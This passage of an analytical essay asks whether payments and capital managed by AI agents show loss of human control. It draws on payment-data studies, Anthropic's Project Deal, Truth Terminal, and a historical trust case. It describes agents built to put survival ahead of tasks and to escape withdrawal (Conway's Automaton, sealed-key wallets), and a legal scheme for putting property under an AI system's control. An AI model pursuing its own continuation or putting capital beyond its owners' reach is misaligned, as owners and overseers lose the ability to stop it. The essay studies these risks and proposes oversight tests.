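The best available measurement comes from 7,244 coding sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the agent used at least one tool. Only 563 of these sessions (7.8%) included a sub-agent. No sub-agent started another, so the longest chain had two links, from the user to an agent and from that agent to a sub-agent.

Product settings may explain part of this. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that, by default, the coding agent Hermes lets an agent create sub-agents but doesn't let those sub-agents create more. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes another coding agent with an adjustable limit on the depth of these chains. If chains grew the day after a provider raised its limit, the growth would be weak evidence about whether users had lost control.

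Long chains may also be inefficient. In He's model, each extra layer loses information as agents brief one another and summarize results, but it also protects the main agent from accumulating errors. The best number of layers is two or three for the sessions studied, and it rises slowly even for enormous tasks. This result applies to dividing up one large job, but agents that hire outside specialists, as Atlas does, may have other reasons to build longer chains.

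Nobody appears to have published chain lengths for agents that spend money. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses depths of one to four, but that range was chosen for a stress test. He's records would also miss any agents hired by an outside service, because the coding agent would receive only the service's reply.

Payment companies and providers could measure chain length if every delegation produced a log entry. The entry would need an identifier for the owner's original task and another for the delegation directly above it. It should also record which companies' agents were involved, what budget and authority passed between them, when that authority expired, and whether it was revoked. An analyst could then start from a payment and count the links back to the owner. Without shared identifiers, the analyst has to guess the links from timing and other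 clues. In the *Observability* stress test, simpler methods of grouping events became unreliable once more than about 20% of tasks overlapped.

The results should be weighted by the amount of each payment. If 99 payments of $10 each pass through one link and a single payment of $50,000 passes through six, the average chain length is 1.05 links when every payment counts equally and about 5.9 when payments are weighted by amount.

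### Which chains suggest lost control

The length of a chain of agents is, by itself, poor evidence of lost control. A company could run ten layers of agents and still check the final orders against its original request and stop every agent with one command. A company with a single sub-agent would have a more serious problem if that sub-agent kept making payments after the company had dismissed the agent that hired it.

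Payments that nobody can trace to an owner are much stronger evidence of lost control. Only someone with the right to revoke an agent's spending authority can do so, and a seller or bank that can't identify that person can't warn them. An auditor could pick 200 agent payments at random, try to trace each to an owner, and confirm the result with that owner, since payment registry entries may be unverified. Some traces will fail for mundane reasons, such as a supplier deleting its logs, so the auditor should also trace a sample of ordinary subcontractors' payments. If 6% of agent payments and 5% of subcontractors' payments can't be traced, agents have added little to an old problem. If the figures are 40% and 5%, owners have probably lost track of much of what agents buy.

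The other sign of lost control would be failed cascading revocation, where sub-agents keep spending after the owner has revoked permission. A company can test for this by extending its revocation rehearsals to a whole chain of agents and recording when each sub-agent makes its last payment. The test should include at least one sub-agent from another provider, because a provider's stop button may work only on its own agents. A single late payment could be due to a lost message. But if sub-agents at many companies kept paying for days, even after their owners had reported the fault, it would be hard to say that owners can withdraw delegation whenever they choose.

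## Trade in which no human decides on either side

The Lisbon booking was with a hotel, where people presumably set the prices. If the hotel used an AI agent to sell its rooms, no person would decide on either side of the sale. But six people would still sleep in the rooms, and the hotel's owners would still get the money.

Whether such trade suggests lost control depends on whether any person wants the result. Sometimes agents act for people on both sides, as when one person's agent sells a bicycle to the agent of someone who wants to ride it. An agent may also buy something that no person wants for its own sake but that the agent needs for work a person ordered. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine mentions that the blockchain data for the article cost $0.47. The data came from a company that charges software for each request, and it was useful only because someone wanted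 the article. Agents could also trade when no person ordered the work or has any use for the result.

Only trade without a human beneficiary directly supports the view that humans are losing control. It resembles the end state that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which most economic activity serves purposes that mean nothing to people.

### Agents that haggle for their owners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that acted for both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office volunteered for a one-week market for their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted, what they would pay and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees again. They made 186 deals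 worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market, only one of which counted. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most powerful model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus agents earned an average of $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was only $12. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

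The owners barely noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily occur by chance. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. A real preference might not show up in a group this small, and someone happy with a purchase may not care about $2. Still, an owner's satisfaction seems a poor measure of how well an agent bargains.

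The volunteers worked for Anthropic, which makes the agents, and were spending its money, so they were probably unusually forgiving. Forty-six percent said they would pay for a similar service. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the more powerful one gets better deals. It says the experiment doesn't reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

Two of the purchases show how hard it can be to say whom a trade is for. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It was acting for him, although he had little use for a second one. Another employee allowed her agent to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. This too was ordinary delegation, because she had approved the gift and set the limit. Buying itself presents without permission would have been much better evidence of lost control.

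### How one human purchase becomes many

Businesses buy many things only to make something else, as when a bakery buys flour to make bread. Economists call these purchases intermediate demand. GDP leaves them out to avoid counting the flour twice, but a total of agents' payments includes every such purchase the agents make.

Suppose a person pays an agent $1 for a market report. The agent spends 60 cents of it on data from a second agent, which spends 60% of that, or 36 cents, on computing from a third, and so on. The total trade is

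1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2.50

If each seller instead spends 90 cents of every dollar it receives on further agent purchases, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or $10. Trade has quadrupled, but the person still wants one report and pays $1 for it.

| Spent on further agent purchases, per dollar received | Total trade | Paid by the person | Paid by agents | Kept by sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
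| 60 cents | $2.50 | $1 | $1.50 | $1 |
| 90 cents | $10 | $1 | $9 | $1 |

Trade between agents alone rises sixfold. The last column shows the amount that sellers don't pass on, which is 40% of $2.50 or 10% of $10, in both cases the $1 that the person paid. If the sellers' owners collect that money, people receive as much from the chain as they put in, however large total trade grows.

Specialization could produce such a rise. An agent that used to collect web pages itself might start buying them from Firecrawl, which Levine says charges $0.01 per query. The agent's owner would get the same report, but part of the work would now count as trade. If one company bought all the sellers in the chain, most of that trade could disappear from the statistics.

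The formula assumes the chain never ends. If 90 cents of each dollar is spent again but the chain stops after two further purchases, the first dollar produces only $2.71 of trade. The coding sessions with Claude Code and Codex contained no long chains, so the multiplication may be modest for now. Those records can't rule out longer chains among agents that pay outside services.

### What payment records show about agents

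The best public records of software buying from software come from x402, a protocol in which a program signs a stablecoin payment for each request. A company called a facilitator checks the signed payment, posts it to a blockchain and pays the network fee.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study published by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) looked for agents in these records. Known facilitators on the blockchains Base, Solana and Polygon had handled about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025, an average of roughly 26 cents per payment.

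Hodge first removed money that addresses paid to themselves, then bulk flows from only one or two payers, then sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. That left $25.62 million that looked like real commerce.

Agents accounted for an estimated 7.5% of the screened commerce under a permissive test and 0.6% under a strict one. The permissive test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount, on the assumption that an agent tries different services while a script keeps paying the same price. The strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller.

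| What the figure includes | Value | Share of the $52.7m |
|---|---|---|
| All payments through known facilitators | $52.7m | 100% |
| Payments left after the three screens | $25.62m | 49% |
| Payments that pass the permissive test | about $1.9m | 3.6% |
| Payments that pass the strict test | about $0.15m | 0.3% |

Hodge needed indirect tests because a script and an agent leave the same payment record. Suppose two programs each pay a cent for a weather forecast every morning. One is a script that a programmer set to pay at seven o'clock whatever happens. The other is an agent whose language model decides each day that a forecast is needed to plan deliveries. The blockchain stores the addresses, amount and time of both payments, but not what led to them.

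The tests may miss many agents. Hodge acknowledges that a single-purpose agent that repeatedly pays one service would look like a script. Agents whose purchases average more than a dollar fail both tests, and a new agent fails the strict one. The screens also remove genuine purchases from sellers with fewer than ten buyers. The true share could therefore be above 7.5%, although Hodge presents the two results as bounds. The tests can also mistake a simple script for an agent, because a script that pays according to how much data it receives will show varying amounts.

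Hodge estimates that agents moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month during 2026. That roughly agrees with the strict test's average of about $9,600 a month over 16 months. TRM sells blockchain compliance tools, and the study ends by calling for more compliance, but a low estimate of agent activity doesn't obviously help the company's business.

The study also notes that no person approves these payments one by one, though owners can still limit them in advance.

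### Wash trading

Much of what the screens removed may be wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or send money in circles to make a market look busy. With x402 this costs almost nothing. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the facilitator pays the network fee and that the blockchain doesn't record who controls a payment. Someone with $10 and two wallets could send the money between them 10,000 times in a day and report $100,000 of trade. In the intermediate-demand formula, this is the case where sellers pass on the whole dollar, so the total has no limit.

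But wash trading usually benefits a human who wants a service or a token to look popular. It makes the agent economy look busier than it is, but it isn't evidence that the economy has stopped serving people. Some self-payment is harmless, such as when a developer tests new software.

The data company Artemis runs a filter that labels each x402 transaction "real" or "gamed". According to the research firm Four Pillars, gamed transactions averaged 63.94% of the total from November 9, 2025 to February 7, 2026, and reached 90.21% on one day. In another note, Four Pillars (2026) reports that the gamed share had fallen from around 90% to the 20% range by early 2026. Vaughn, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that Artemis estimates the share at about half.

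These figures cover different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. But Artemis keeps changing the filter, and it doesn't publish the details because projects could use them to avoid detection, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in gamed transactions came from changes to the filter. Four Pillars interprets the newer activity as agents beginning to hire one another, but less wash trading doesn't show that agents made the remaining payments.

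### Why the published totals disagree

Levine compares three figures for the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing the protocol's own website. Blockchain data from the company Allium showed about $3 million, and Artemis's filter reduced the estimate to $1.6 million. Levine chose the lowest figure despite being a partner at a16z crypto, which invests in the industry and has an interest in making the market look large.

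Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports 109.6 million transactions worth $15.0 million over the longer period from May 2025 to April 21, 2026. Visa commissioned this research with Artemis, which excluded the wash trading and testing it identified. The page describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give an average of about 14 cents. The description may refer to the typical payment, since a few large payments can raise the average far above it.

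The crypto company Keyrock reported $73 million in 176 million transactions over nearly the same months (cited in OpenZeppelin, 2026). That is almost five times Visa's adjusted figure and more than TRM found over a longer period. Others have since used Keyrock's total as a measure of what AI does. The title of the OECD's *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, attributes the whole amount to agents. Hodge's results suggest that agents made only a small part of such payments.

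The largest total comes from Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), which counted $2.59 billion in 18.3 million payments in August 2026. Bitquery included every transfer in which one party signs an authorization to send the stablecoin USDC and another party submits it to the blockchain. Many businesses use such transfers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) treats counts of this kind as upper bounds because these transfers look the same as x402 payments on the blockchain. About 88% of the $2.59 billion went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains and is unrelated to agents. Without it, the August total falls to $317 million, much of which also comes from ordinary traders and shoppers.

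Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, emphasizes the number of payments. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* reports its count of more than 138 million x402 payments on Base since May 2025, over 87% of them between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. The count was about 1,500 in mid-2025, according to wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. The growth is large, but Ling and colleagues consider the number of payments the easiest figure to manufacture.

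| Source | What it counted | Payments | Value | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | Known facilitators on three blockchains, from May 2025 | 198.9m | $52.7m | TRM sells compliance tools |
| Visa | x402 to April 2026, without identified wash trading and tests | 109.6m | $15.0m | Visa runs a card network and helped build a rival protocol |
| OpenZeppelin, citing Keyrock | Agent payments, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176m | $73m | OpenZeppelin sells security services |
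| BTC-ECHO, citing Chainalysis | x402 on Base, from May 2025 | 138m | Not given | Chainalysis sells blockchain analysis |
| Bitquery | All signed USDC transfers on five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3m | $2.59bn | Bitquery sells blockchain data |
| Levine | 30 days of x402, after Artemis's filter | Not given | $1.6m | a16z crypto invests in the industry |

TRM's and Visa's reports are the most useful for judging the size of this market because both companies disclose what they removed from their totals. TRM's adjusted total is $25.62 million and Visa's is $15.0 million, which are fairly close given that TRM's covers several more months and uses different filters.

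Agents probably spend much more on purchases for identifiable shoppers. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales this year. The forecast amount is about 750 times what passed TRM's permissive test in 16 months.

### Tracing trade to a person

Two payment loops made up 83% of the payments that Bitquery attributes to agents. In the first, a wallet on Base that at first looks like an agent with no human purpose made 13.2 million payments to a single address over 52 days, about three every second, at roughly seven tenths of a cent each. The recipient made only six payments of its own. In the second, a few hundred addresses on Polygon sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others, about $57,000 in total.

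Both could have ordinary explanations. A company might be paying a data service per request, or a promoter might be inflating the count. Bitquery itself acknowledges that a blockchain doesn't show whether an AI controls a wallet. Nobody has identified who benefits from the loops, which is much weaker evidence than knowing that no one does.

A better indicator than total volume would be

traceable share = agent trade traced to a human purchase or beneficiary ÷ all agent trade

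An auditor would measure both amounts in dollars, using a random sample of payments. The auditor would try to trace each payment back to the person who funded it and forward to what it helped produce. Finding an owner isn't enough, because an owner may have the right to stop a payment without knowing what it was for.

Suppose the sampled trade is worth $1,000. The auditor traces $700 to reports, holidays and other things that people ordered. Records for another $200 are incomplete. Complete records for the last $100 show agents buying from one another without serving any person's purchase or profit. The share traceable to people is therefore between 70% and 90%. Only the last $100 directly supports the loss-of-control reading, and counting the $200 with incomplete records as well would make the problem look three times as large.

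Almost everything on x402 might fall into the incomplete group today. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* could name the agent behind only 584 of 39,843 paying addresses, or 1.5%, though the tracker is little known and its figures need independent checking. Hodge adds that people who register an agent's address declare its owner voluntarily, and that nobody verifies the claim. Facilitators could help by keeping a private reference to the original order, which an auditor could check without publishing the customer's name.

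Spending is harder to trace to a human beneficiary when the buyer is a company. If a hotel's agent buys electricity, the guests benefit, but if a company sells computing only to other AI companies, the auditor has to follow the sales until goods or profits reach a person. A person who only collects the profits still counts as a beneficiary, so Davidson's imagined future, in which AI does the work and people own the capital, would have a traceable share close to 100%.

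The auditor should also record how much reaches people. In the opposing case Davidson constructed, every payment could have a human beneficiary on paper, but that person would receive less than a cent of each dollar's value. In the intermediate-demand example, the sellers' owners should together receive about $1 for each dollar that people spend. A large and lasting shortfall would need an explanation, though the cause might be ordinary investment.

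### What happens when human funding stops

If agent trade exists to serve people, it should shrink when people stop paying for it. Suppose the person who wanted a $1 market report bought one every day and then stopped. Suppose also that each round of purchases between agents takes a day. If sellers spend 60 cents of each dollar they receive buying from other agents, trade falls below 1% of its former level after ten days. If they spend 90 cents, trade is at 35% after ten days and takes 44 days to fall below 1%.

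Agents can therefore keep trading for weeks after the last human payment while depending completely on human money, and for longer if they have savings in their wallets. Whether trade keeps falling as expected is better evidence of that dependence. If trade stayed at 20% of its former level for a year, the agents would have to be getting money from somewhere else, such as their own investments.

Of the wallets first funded in the third quarter of 2025, 70.6% received more money within 30 days, according to Chainalysis data in the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*. For those first funded in the second quarter of 2026, the figure was 89.3%. Both figures include only wallets that made payments on at least two different days.

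Chainalysis takes the refills as a sign that people are using x402 for more than one-off trials. The refills also suggest that most of these wallets depend on outside money, which fits ordinary delegation. But the percentages don't show whether a person, a company's automatic system or another agent sent the money. They could also have risen because owners now deposit less at a time, since a wallet that starts with $5 needs a refill sooner than one that starts with $500.

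A wallet company could test this by randomly choosing 1,000 wallets whose owners had agreed to take part, then holding back automatic refills until a person confirmed that the agent's work was still wanted. Suppose owners confirm 900 within a week, 80 wallets run out of money without anyone complaining, and 20 keep trading without a refill. The agents using those 80 wallets were probably working for nobody, but they stopped trading when the money ran out, so they look more like forgotten subscriptions than agents beyond human control.

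The company would need to look more closely at the 20 that kept trading. Some may have large balances, and others may sell services to people, which would make them ordinary businesses with automated staff. If the rest received money only from one another, and no person used their services or collected their profits, they would be good evidence of trade without a human beneficiary. The company should then find out whether their owners could still shut them down.

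## Capital that agents reinvest automatically

An agent that keeps trading after people stop funding it needs money from somewhere else, and investment is an obvious source. Suppose an agent manages $100,000 and earns 15% in a year. If it reinvests the $15,000, the same 15% return earns $17,250 the next year, and its capital can keep growing this way without new funding from people.

The owner can break this loop by withdrawing the return, so who can withdraw money from a fund matters more than how large the fund has become.

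### From a tiny share to half

If agent-managed capital grows at a yearly rate *g* and all other capital grows at a rate *h*, then each year the ratio of the first to the second changes by a factor of

(1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *h*)

Suppose agents manage 0.01% of all capital, an invented figure, and other capital grows by 5% a year. The ratio of agent-managed capital to other capital has to rise 9,999-fold before agents manage half of the total. If the capital they manage grows by 15% a year, the ratio rises by about 9.5% a year and agents reach half in about 101 years. If it grows by 40% a year, the ratio rises by a third each year and they reach half in about 32 years.

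The share looks negligible for much of that time. At 15% growth it is still below 1% after 50 years, so the gap between the two growth rates gives a much earlier warning than the share does.

That gap can be misleading if owners are still putting money in. Suppose an agent's fund grows from $10 million to $14 million in a year because owners deposit $3 million, investments return $1.5 million and owners withdraw $0.5 million. The fund has grown by 40%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from returns it kept. The other 30 came from deposits, and that growth ends when owners stop depositing. Agents would reach half of all capital in 32 years at 40% growth, but would take 198 years at 10%.

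### How long high returns can last

At 15% growth for 101 years, $1 billion becomes about $1,350 trillion. Few investors would expect to find good uses for that much money.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why returns might hold up anyway. Today, extra capital soon becomes less useful because it needs workers to use it. A third hammer, for example, adds little for someone with two hands. If robots could do all the work, including building more robots, that limit would disappear, and capital could keep growing without lowering its returns.

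Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that this requires much more than workers being easy to replace. Savers will postpone spending only for a return of perhaps 3% to 5% a year after depreciation. Capital grows without limit only if its return stays above that threshold no matter how much capital exists, and a shortage of land or anything else could pull the return below it. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income might rise to 60% or 70% and then level off.

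Rapid progress also makes equipment obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run much of AI, lose 30% of their value each year. A fund with $1 million of these chips would have to reinvest $300,000 a year to maintain its value, and need a 35% return before depreciation to grow by 5%.

Albrecht's argument is about capital in general, so it makes a century of very fast growth less likely without ruling out that agents' funds would outgrow the rest. But under the Astral Codex Ten argument's assumption that everyone could hire an equally good AI adviser, funds would earn similar returns, and those that paid out least would grow fastest.

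### What withdrawals reveal

If owners take out 10% of the capital each year, a 15% return leaves 5% growth and the agents' share never rises.

| Owners withdraw each year | Growth left from a 15% return | Time for agents to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 101 years |
| 5% of the capital | 10% | 198 years |
| 8% of the capital | 7% | 488 years |
| 10% of the capital | 5% | Never |

The withdrawal rate is the money owners take out in a year divided by the capital at the start of that year. It is a fairly direct sign of who controls the capital, since an owner who regularly withdraws money and spends it has some control. A rate of zero is harder to interpret, because a person saving for retirement may reinvest every dividend for 30 years and still be free to withdraw everything at any time.

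A wallet company or bank could settle this by asking a random sample of owners to withdraw 1% of their money, then recording how many received it and how long it took. It should also record where other payments went, because a fund that pays 8% a year in fees to its provider and nothing to its owner grows at the same rate as an otherwise identical fund that pays the 8% to its owner.

A fund that reinvests everything is ordinary delegation if its owner can withdraw the money at any time. An arrangement that forbids withdrawal is different, even if a person set it up freely, because the money keeps compounding after that person, or everyone, has changed their mind. An agent that pays its own running costs could be either, depending on whether its owner can still empty its wallet.

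### Truth Terminal's fortune

The best-known AI with money held in its name is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand performance artist and researcher Andy Ayrey created in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, which IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* describes as a one-time grant. In October 2024, an anonymous user created Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency inspired by the bot's posts, and sent some to the bot's wallet. The bot posted about the coin and the price rose. According to the crypto encyclopedia IQ.wiki, the wallet's holdings, including 1.93 million GOAT, were at one point worth more than $832,000.

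Other people then sent coins of their own, hoping that the bot would promote those coins. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin* valued the wallet at around $40 million, with only about $1.5 million of that in GOAT. It dates this valuation to April 2024, six months before GOAT existed, so at least the date is wrong. Selling such large holdings would probably have lowered their prices.

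This fortune came from gifts and rising prices, with no sign that the bot had invested well and kept the returns. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* reports that the bot can produce only text and memes and cannot trade. Ayrey managed the wallet. He said he would transfer it to a trust or similar body and leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent process for governing them. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that Ayrey himself sold the bot's holding of another coin, Fartcoin, privately and on condition that the buyer hold it responsibly.

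Ayrey also influences the bot's apparent preferences by selecting among branches of its output, as he told an interviewer (Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*). He compared its wallet to a child star's trust fund, which seems right, since he discusses spending with the bot but controls the money. The bot therefore hardly managed the $40 million.

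That could change. The BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) reports that Ayrey is building a non-profit foundation to protect the bot's autonomy until governments give AI systems legal rights. The foundation's effect on control will depend on its rules, especially those on who may withdraw money and who may replace the people in charge.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

Conway's Automaton comes closer to supporting itself. Sigil Wen, who leads the project, published it as free software for anyone to run. Conway's documentation describes an agent that can improve and copy itself with no human operator, and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to Bankless's *Web 4 cost of autonomy*, the agent monitors its wallet as it works, spends less when the balance runs low and stops when it reaches zero. It can buy computing from a marketplace called Conway Cloud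 without a person opening an account or approving the purchase. Bankless finds it somewhat concerning that the design puts survival ahead of completing tasks.

In February 2026 Wen claimed that thousands of agents were already running and draining $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed to earn money (TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026)). He has a stake in the project's success, and spending $1,000 of credit is much easier than earning it.

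The few available accounts from individual agents are no more encouraging, and nobody has verified them. The blogger samiopenlife, in *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, writes as an agent with a budget of $30 a day. One publishing platform suspended the agent's account, and a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids. Its earnings would have paid for less than two days of computing, so somebody else covered the other $2,320. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, by Tiphis, describes an agent that had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours, but that shows little about its income if someone funded its wallet at the start.

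An agent that costs $30 a day to run costs $10,950 a year. If it earned 15% a year on its savings and had no other income, it would need $73,000 in savings to cover that. With $219,000, its savings would grow by 10% a year. Agents with less than $73,000 would therefore use up their savings and stop running, while a few with much more could keep growing theirs.

Automaton also depends on people. The software is public, but the cryptocurrency exchange OKX describes the services that keep it running as closed and under Conway's commercial control. Wen reported buying more servers for Conway Cloud. He could presumably cut off any agent that relied on them, although its owner might move it to another computer.

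Some designs make it harder for anyone to take the money back. Autonomys' *An AI agent that manages its own compute and remembers itself* describes an agent that buys computing with contributions from users. Sealed hardware generates the agent's wallet key, which no person ever sees. If this vendor's account of its own technology is accurate, contributors can't recover their money unless the program allows it. Whoever operates the machine could probably still end the spending by switching it off, but that might leave the money stuck in the wallet, whereas the owner of an ordinary account can stop an agent and keep the balance.

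### Thellusson's will

Long before AI, people worried about capital that nobody could withdraw. Peter Thellusson, one of England's richest merchant bankers, died in 1797. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) recounts that he left modest sums to his family and put the remaining £600,000 or so into a trust. The trustees had to reinvest the income in land until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive or in the womb at his death had died. The fortune would then go to the eldest male descendants of his three sons, so nobody alive when he died could receive any of it.

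According to the law report of the family's first challenge, the fund would exceed £19 million after 70 years at 5% compound interest. The politician Lord Hawkesbury warned that so much property in one person's hands would endanger the state. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called the will unkind and illiberal but upheld it in 1799 because it broke no existing rule. He then brought to Parliament the bill that became the Accumulations Act 1800.

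The Act let people leave instructions to accumulate income for only one of four periods:

- the life of the person giving the instruction;
- 21 years after that person's death;
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb at the death;
- the childhood of anyone who would be entitled to the income as an adult.

After that, the income went to whoever would otherwise have received it. Parliament limited how long the dead could stop the living from spending the income, but not how large a fortune could grow. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's will, so his trust continued until the death in 1856 of the last of the nine relatives whose lives set its length.

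By 1859 the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds. The trust had lasted 59 years instead of 70, but at 5% the estate would still have grown to about £10.7 million. It never earned that much; its income at Thellusson's death was nearly £20,000 a year, or about 3.3% of its value.

Lawyers took a good deal of that income. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, an 1833 bill to rescue the estate put law and management costs since 1797 at £178,827, or about £5,000 a year. One member said the current annual costs were £9,000, and another said £3,000. After costs of £5,000 a year, about £15,000 a year should have been left to reinvest, which would have added £540,000 by 1833 even without compounding. Other losses must have mattered too. One member said the family had directed the purchases of land, and much of the spending had gone to the people with the greatest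 interest in the estate.

Thellusson's fund failed to grow partly because people ran it and other people found ways to get money out. An agent that reinvests automatically might be much cheaper to run and harder to take money from, so the fund's history is weak evidence that an agent's fund would also fail to grow.

Parliament's remedy would also need adjusting. In 21 years, $1 million grows to about $2.8 million at 5%, $19 million at 15% and $1.2 billion at 40%. A time limit that suited Georgian land would barely constrain a fast-growing fund. A government could instead require the owner of any fund that reinvests all its income to renew that instruction every few years. If the owner didn't, the income would go to a named person. The Scottish Law Commission considered a more flexible approach for trusts in general, which would let a court intervene after circumstances had materially changed.

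### Whether AI can own property

An agent can manage capital, and even keep people from withdrawing it, without legally owning it, as the sealed wallet shows. But ownership would let the agent turn to courts and banks for protection, including against the people who created it.

Courts are unlikely to treat software as an owner, but the law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a workaround using company law. A person forms a limited liability company, transfers money to it and adopts an operating agreement that requires it to follow an AI system's decisions. The person then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. The company can still own property because the law treats companies as persons, but the AI system now controls what it does.

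It is doubtful that this would work. Many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern's argument depends on the operating agreement overriding that rule, and a court might well refuse to let it, since the legislators who allowed companies to write their own terms were not trying to create owners without people. The company would also need a bank willing to serve a customer with no human behind it.

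Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against legal personhood for AI, which stop an AI system from owning property in its own name. It is less clear whether these laws block Bayern's scheme, because the owner there is a company. Requiring every company to have a living member who can withdraw its money would address the problem more directly.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi mentions Guive Assadi's suggestion that owning property would give AI systems a stake in the legal system. Zvi argues that AI systems would find it very difficult to operate and transact without property rights, but that if they had those rights, they would eventually own all the capital, even if everyone respected human property. The first claim seems too strong, because agents already transact with their owners' money, just as employees spend their employers' money.

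### Who would own the compounding wealth

Trammell and Patel expect compounding wealth to go to the people who start out richest, save most, take suitable risks and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. On risk, they refer to the Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible over the long run. Under this rule, an investor who can repeatedly make an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning would stake 20% of their wealth each time. After six wins and four losses, that investor is up 22%, while one who staked half each time is down 29%. An agent that reinvests everything can still lose money on good bets if it makes them too large.

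AI might also make commitments easier to keep. Trusts can already stop heirs from spending a fortune quickly, and Trammell and Patel think it may be much easier to bind an AI system to a policy than to bind a person. In the United States, foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. If returns reached 40%, that rule would hardly matter, because assets would still grow by 35% a year, and a 0.01% share would grow to half in about 37 years instead of 32.

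Trammell and Patel suggest a spending minimum for individuals too, which would amount to a compulsory withdrawal rate. They concede that people might meet it with spending that is really investment, such as research. Zvi objects that nobody could define spending properly and the rule would cause enormous waste. A right to withdraw avoids some of these problems because it restores owners' choice over their money without requiring them to consume it.

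Zvi's larger complaint is that Trammell and Patel assume people remain the owners. If wealth goes to whoever saves most, an AI system that could own property and didn't want to consume anything would grow richer than any human family. Zvi finds it odd that Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts to hold a growing share of wealth but don't expect the same of AI. The objection is a good one on their own reasoning, although it depends on AI systems being able to keep what they earn. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that competition would force people to allow that.

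Zvi also quotes people who doubt that legal ownership would survive. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on it to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. If he is right, a law against AI ownership would protect people no better than their title deeds would. Parliament's success in 1800 doesn't resolve this doubt, because the trustees it dealt with obeyed the courts.

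## Loss of human control or control by a few companies

Trammell and Patel expect people to own the wealth that compounds, while Zvi expects AI systems to end up with it. A third possibility is concentration of control, in which most owners lose influence over what agents do with their money and identifiable people at AI companies gain that influence. Unlike in the loss-of-control reading, people still make the decisions.

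Suppose the AI agents of a million households switch to the same brand of washing powder in one week. If a manager at the company that provides the agents took payment to favor that brand, the manager controls the purchases, but if nobody at the company knows why the agents switched, perhaps nobody controls them. The households' bank statements would look the same in both cases.

### Davidson's argument and the reply

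Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in power. He knows of no account that avoids both and is as plausible as power-seeking AI or people using AI to stage a coup.

If AI is aligned, it does what the people in charge of it want. Once citizens' work has little economic value, governments have less reason to look after them, and influence passes to owners of capital, executives and officials. A small elite could let this happen without plotting it, by allowing competition to continue. But for all humans to lose power, the elite would have to lose it too, and Davidson can't see how that would happen when only dozens of people run the leading states and AI companies.

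Badly misaligned AI poses the familiar danger of systems that seek power. Davidson doubts that AI would stay only somewhat misaligned for long. Companies could put millions of AI systems to work on alignment research. If those systems were good enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they weren't, people would probably notice, unless the systems were deliberately hiding it. He allows that AI might remain somewhat misaligned if alignment turned out to be very hard.

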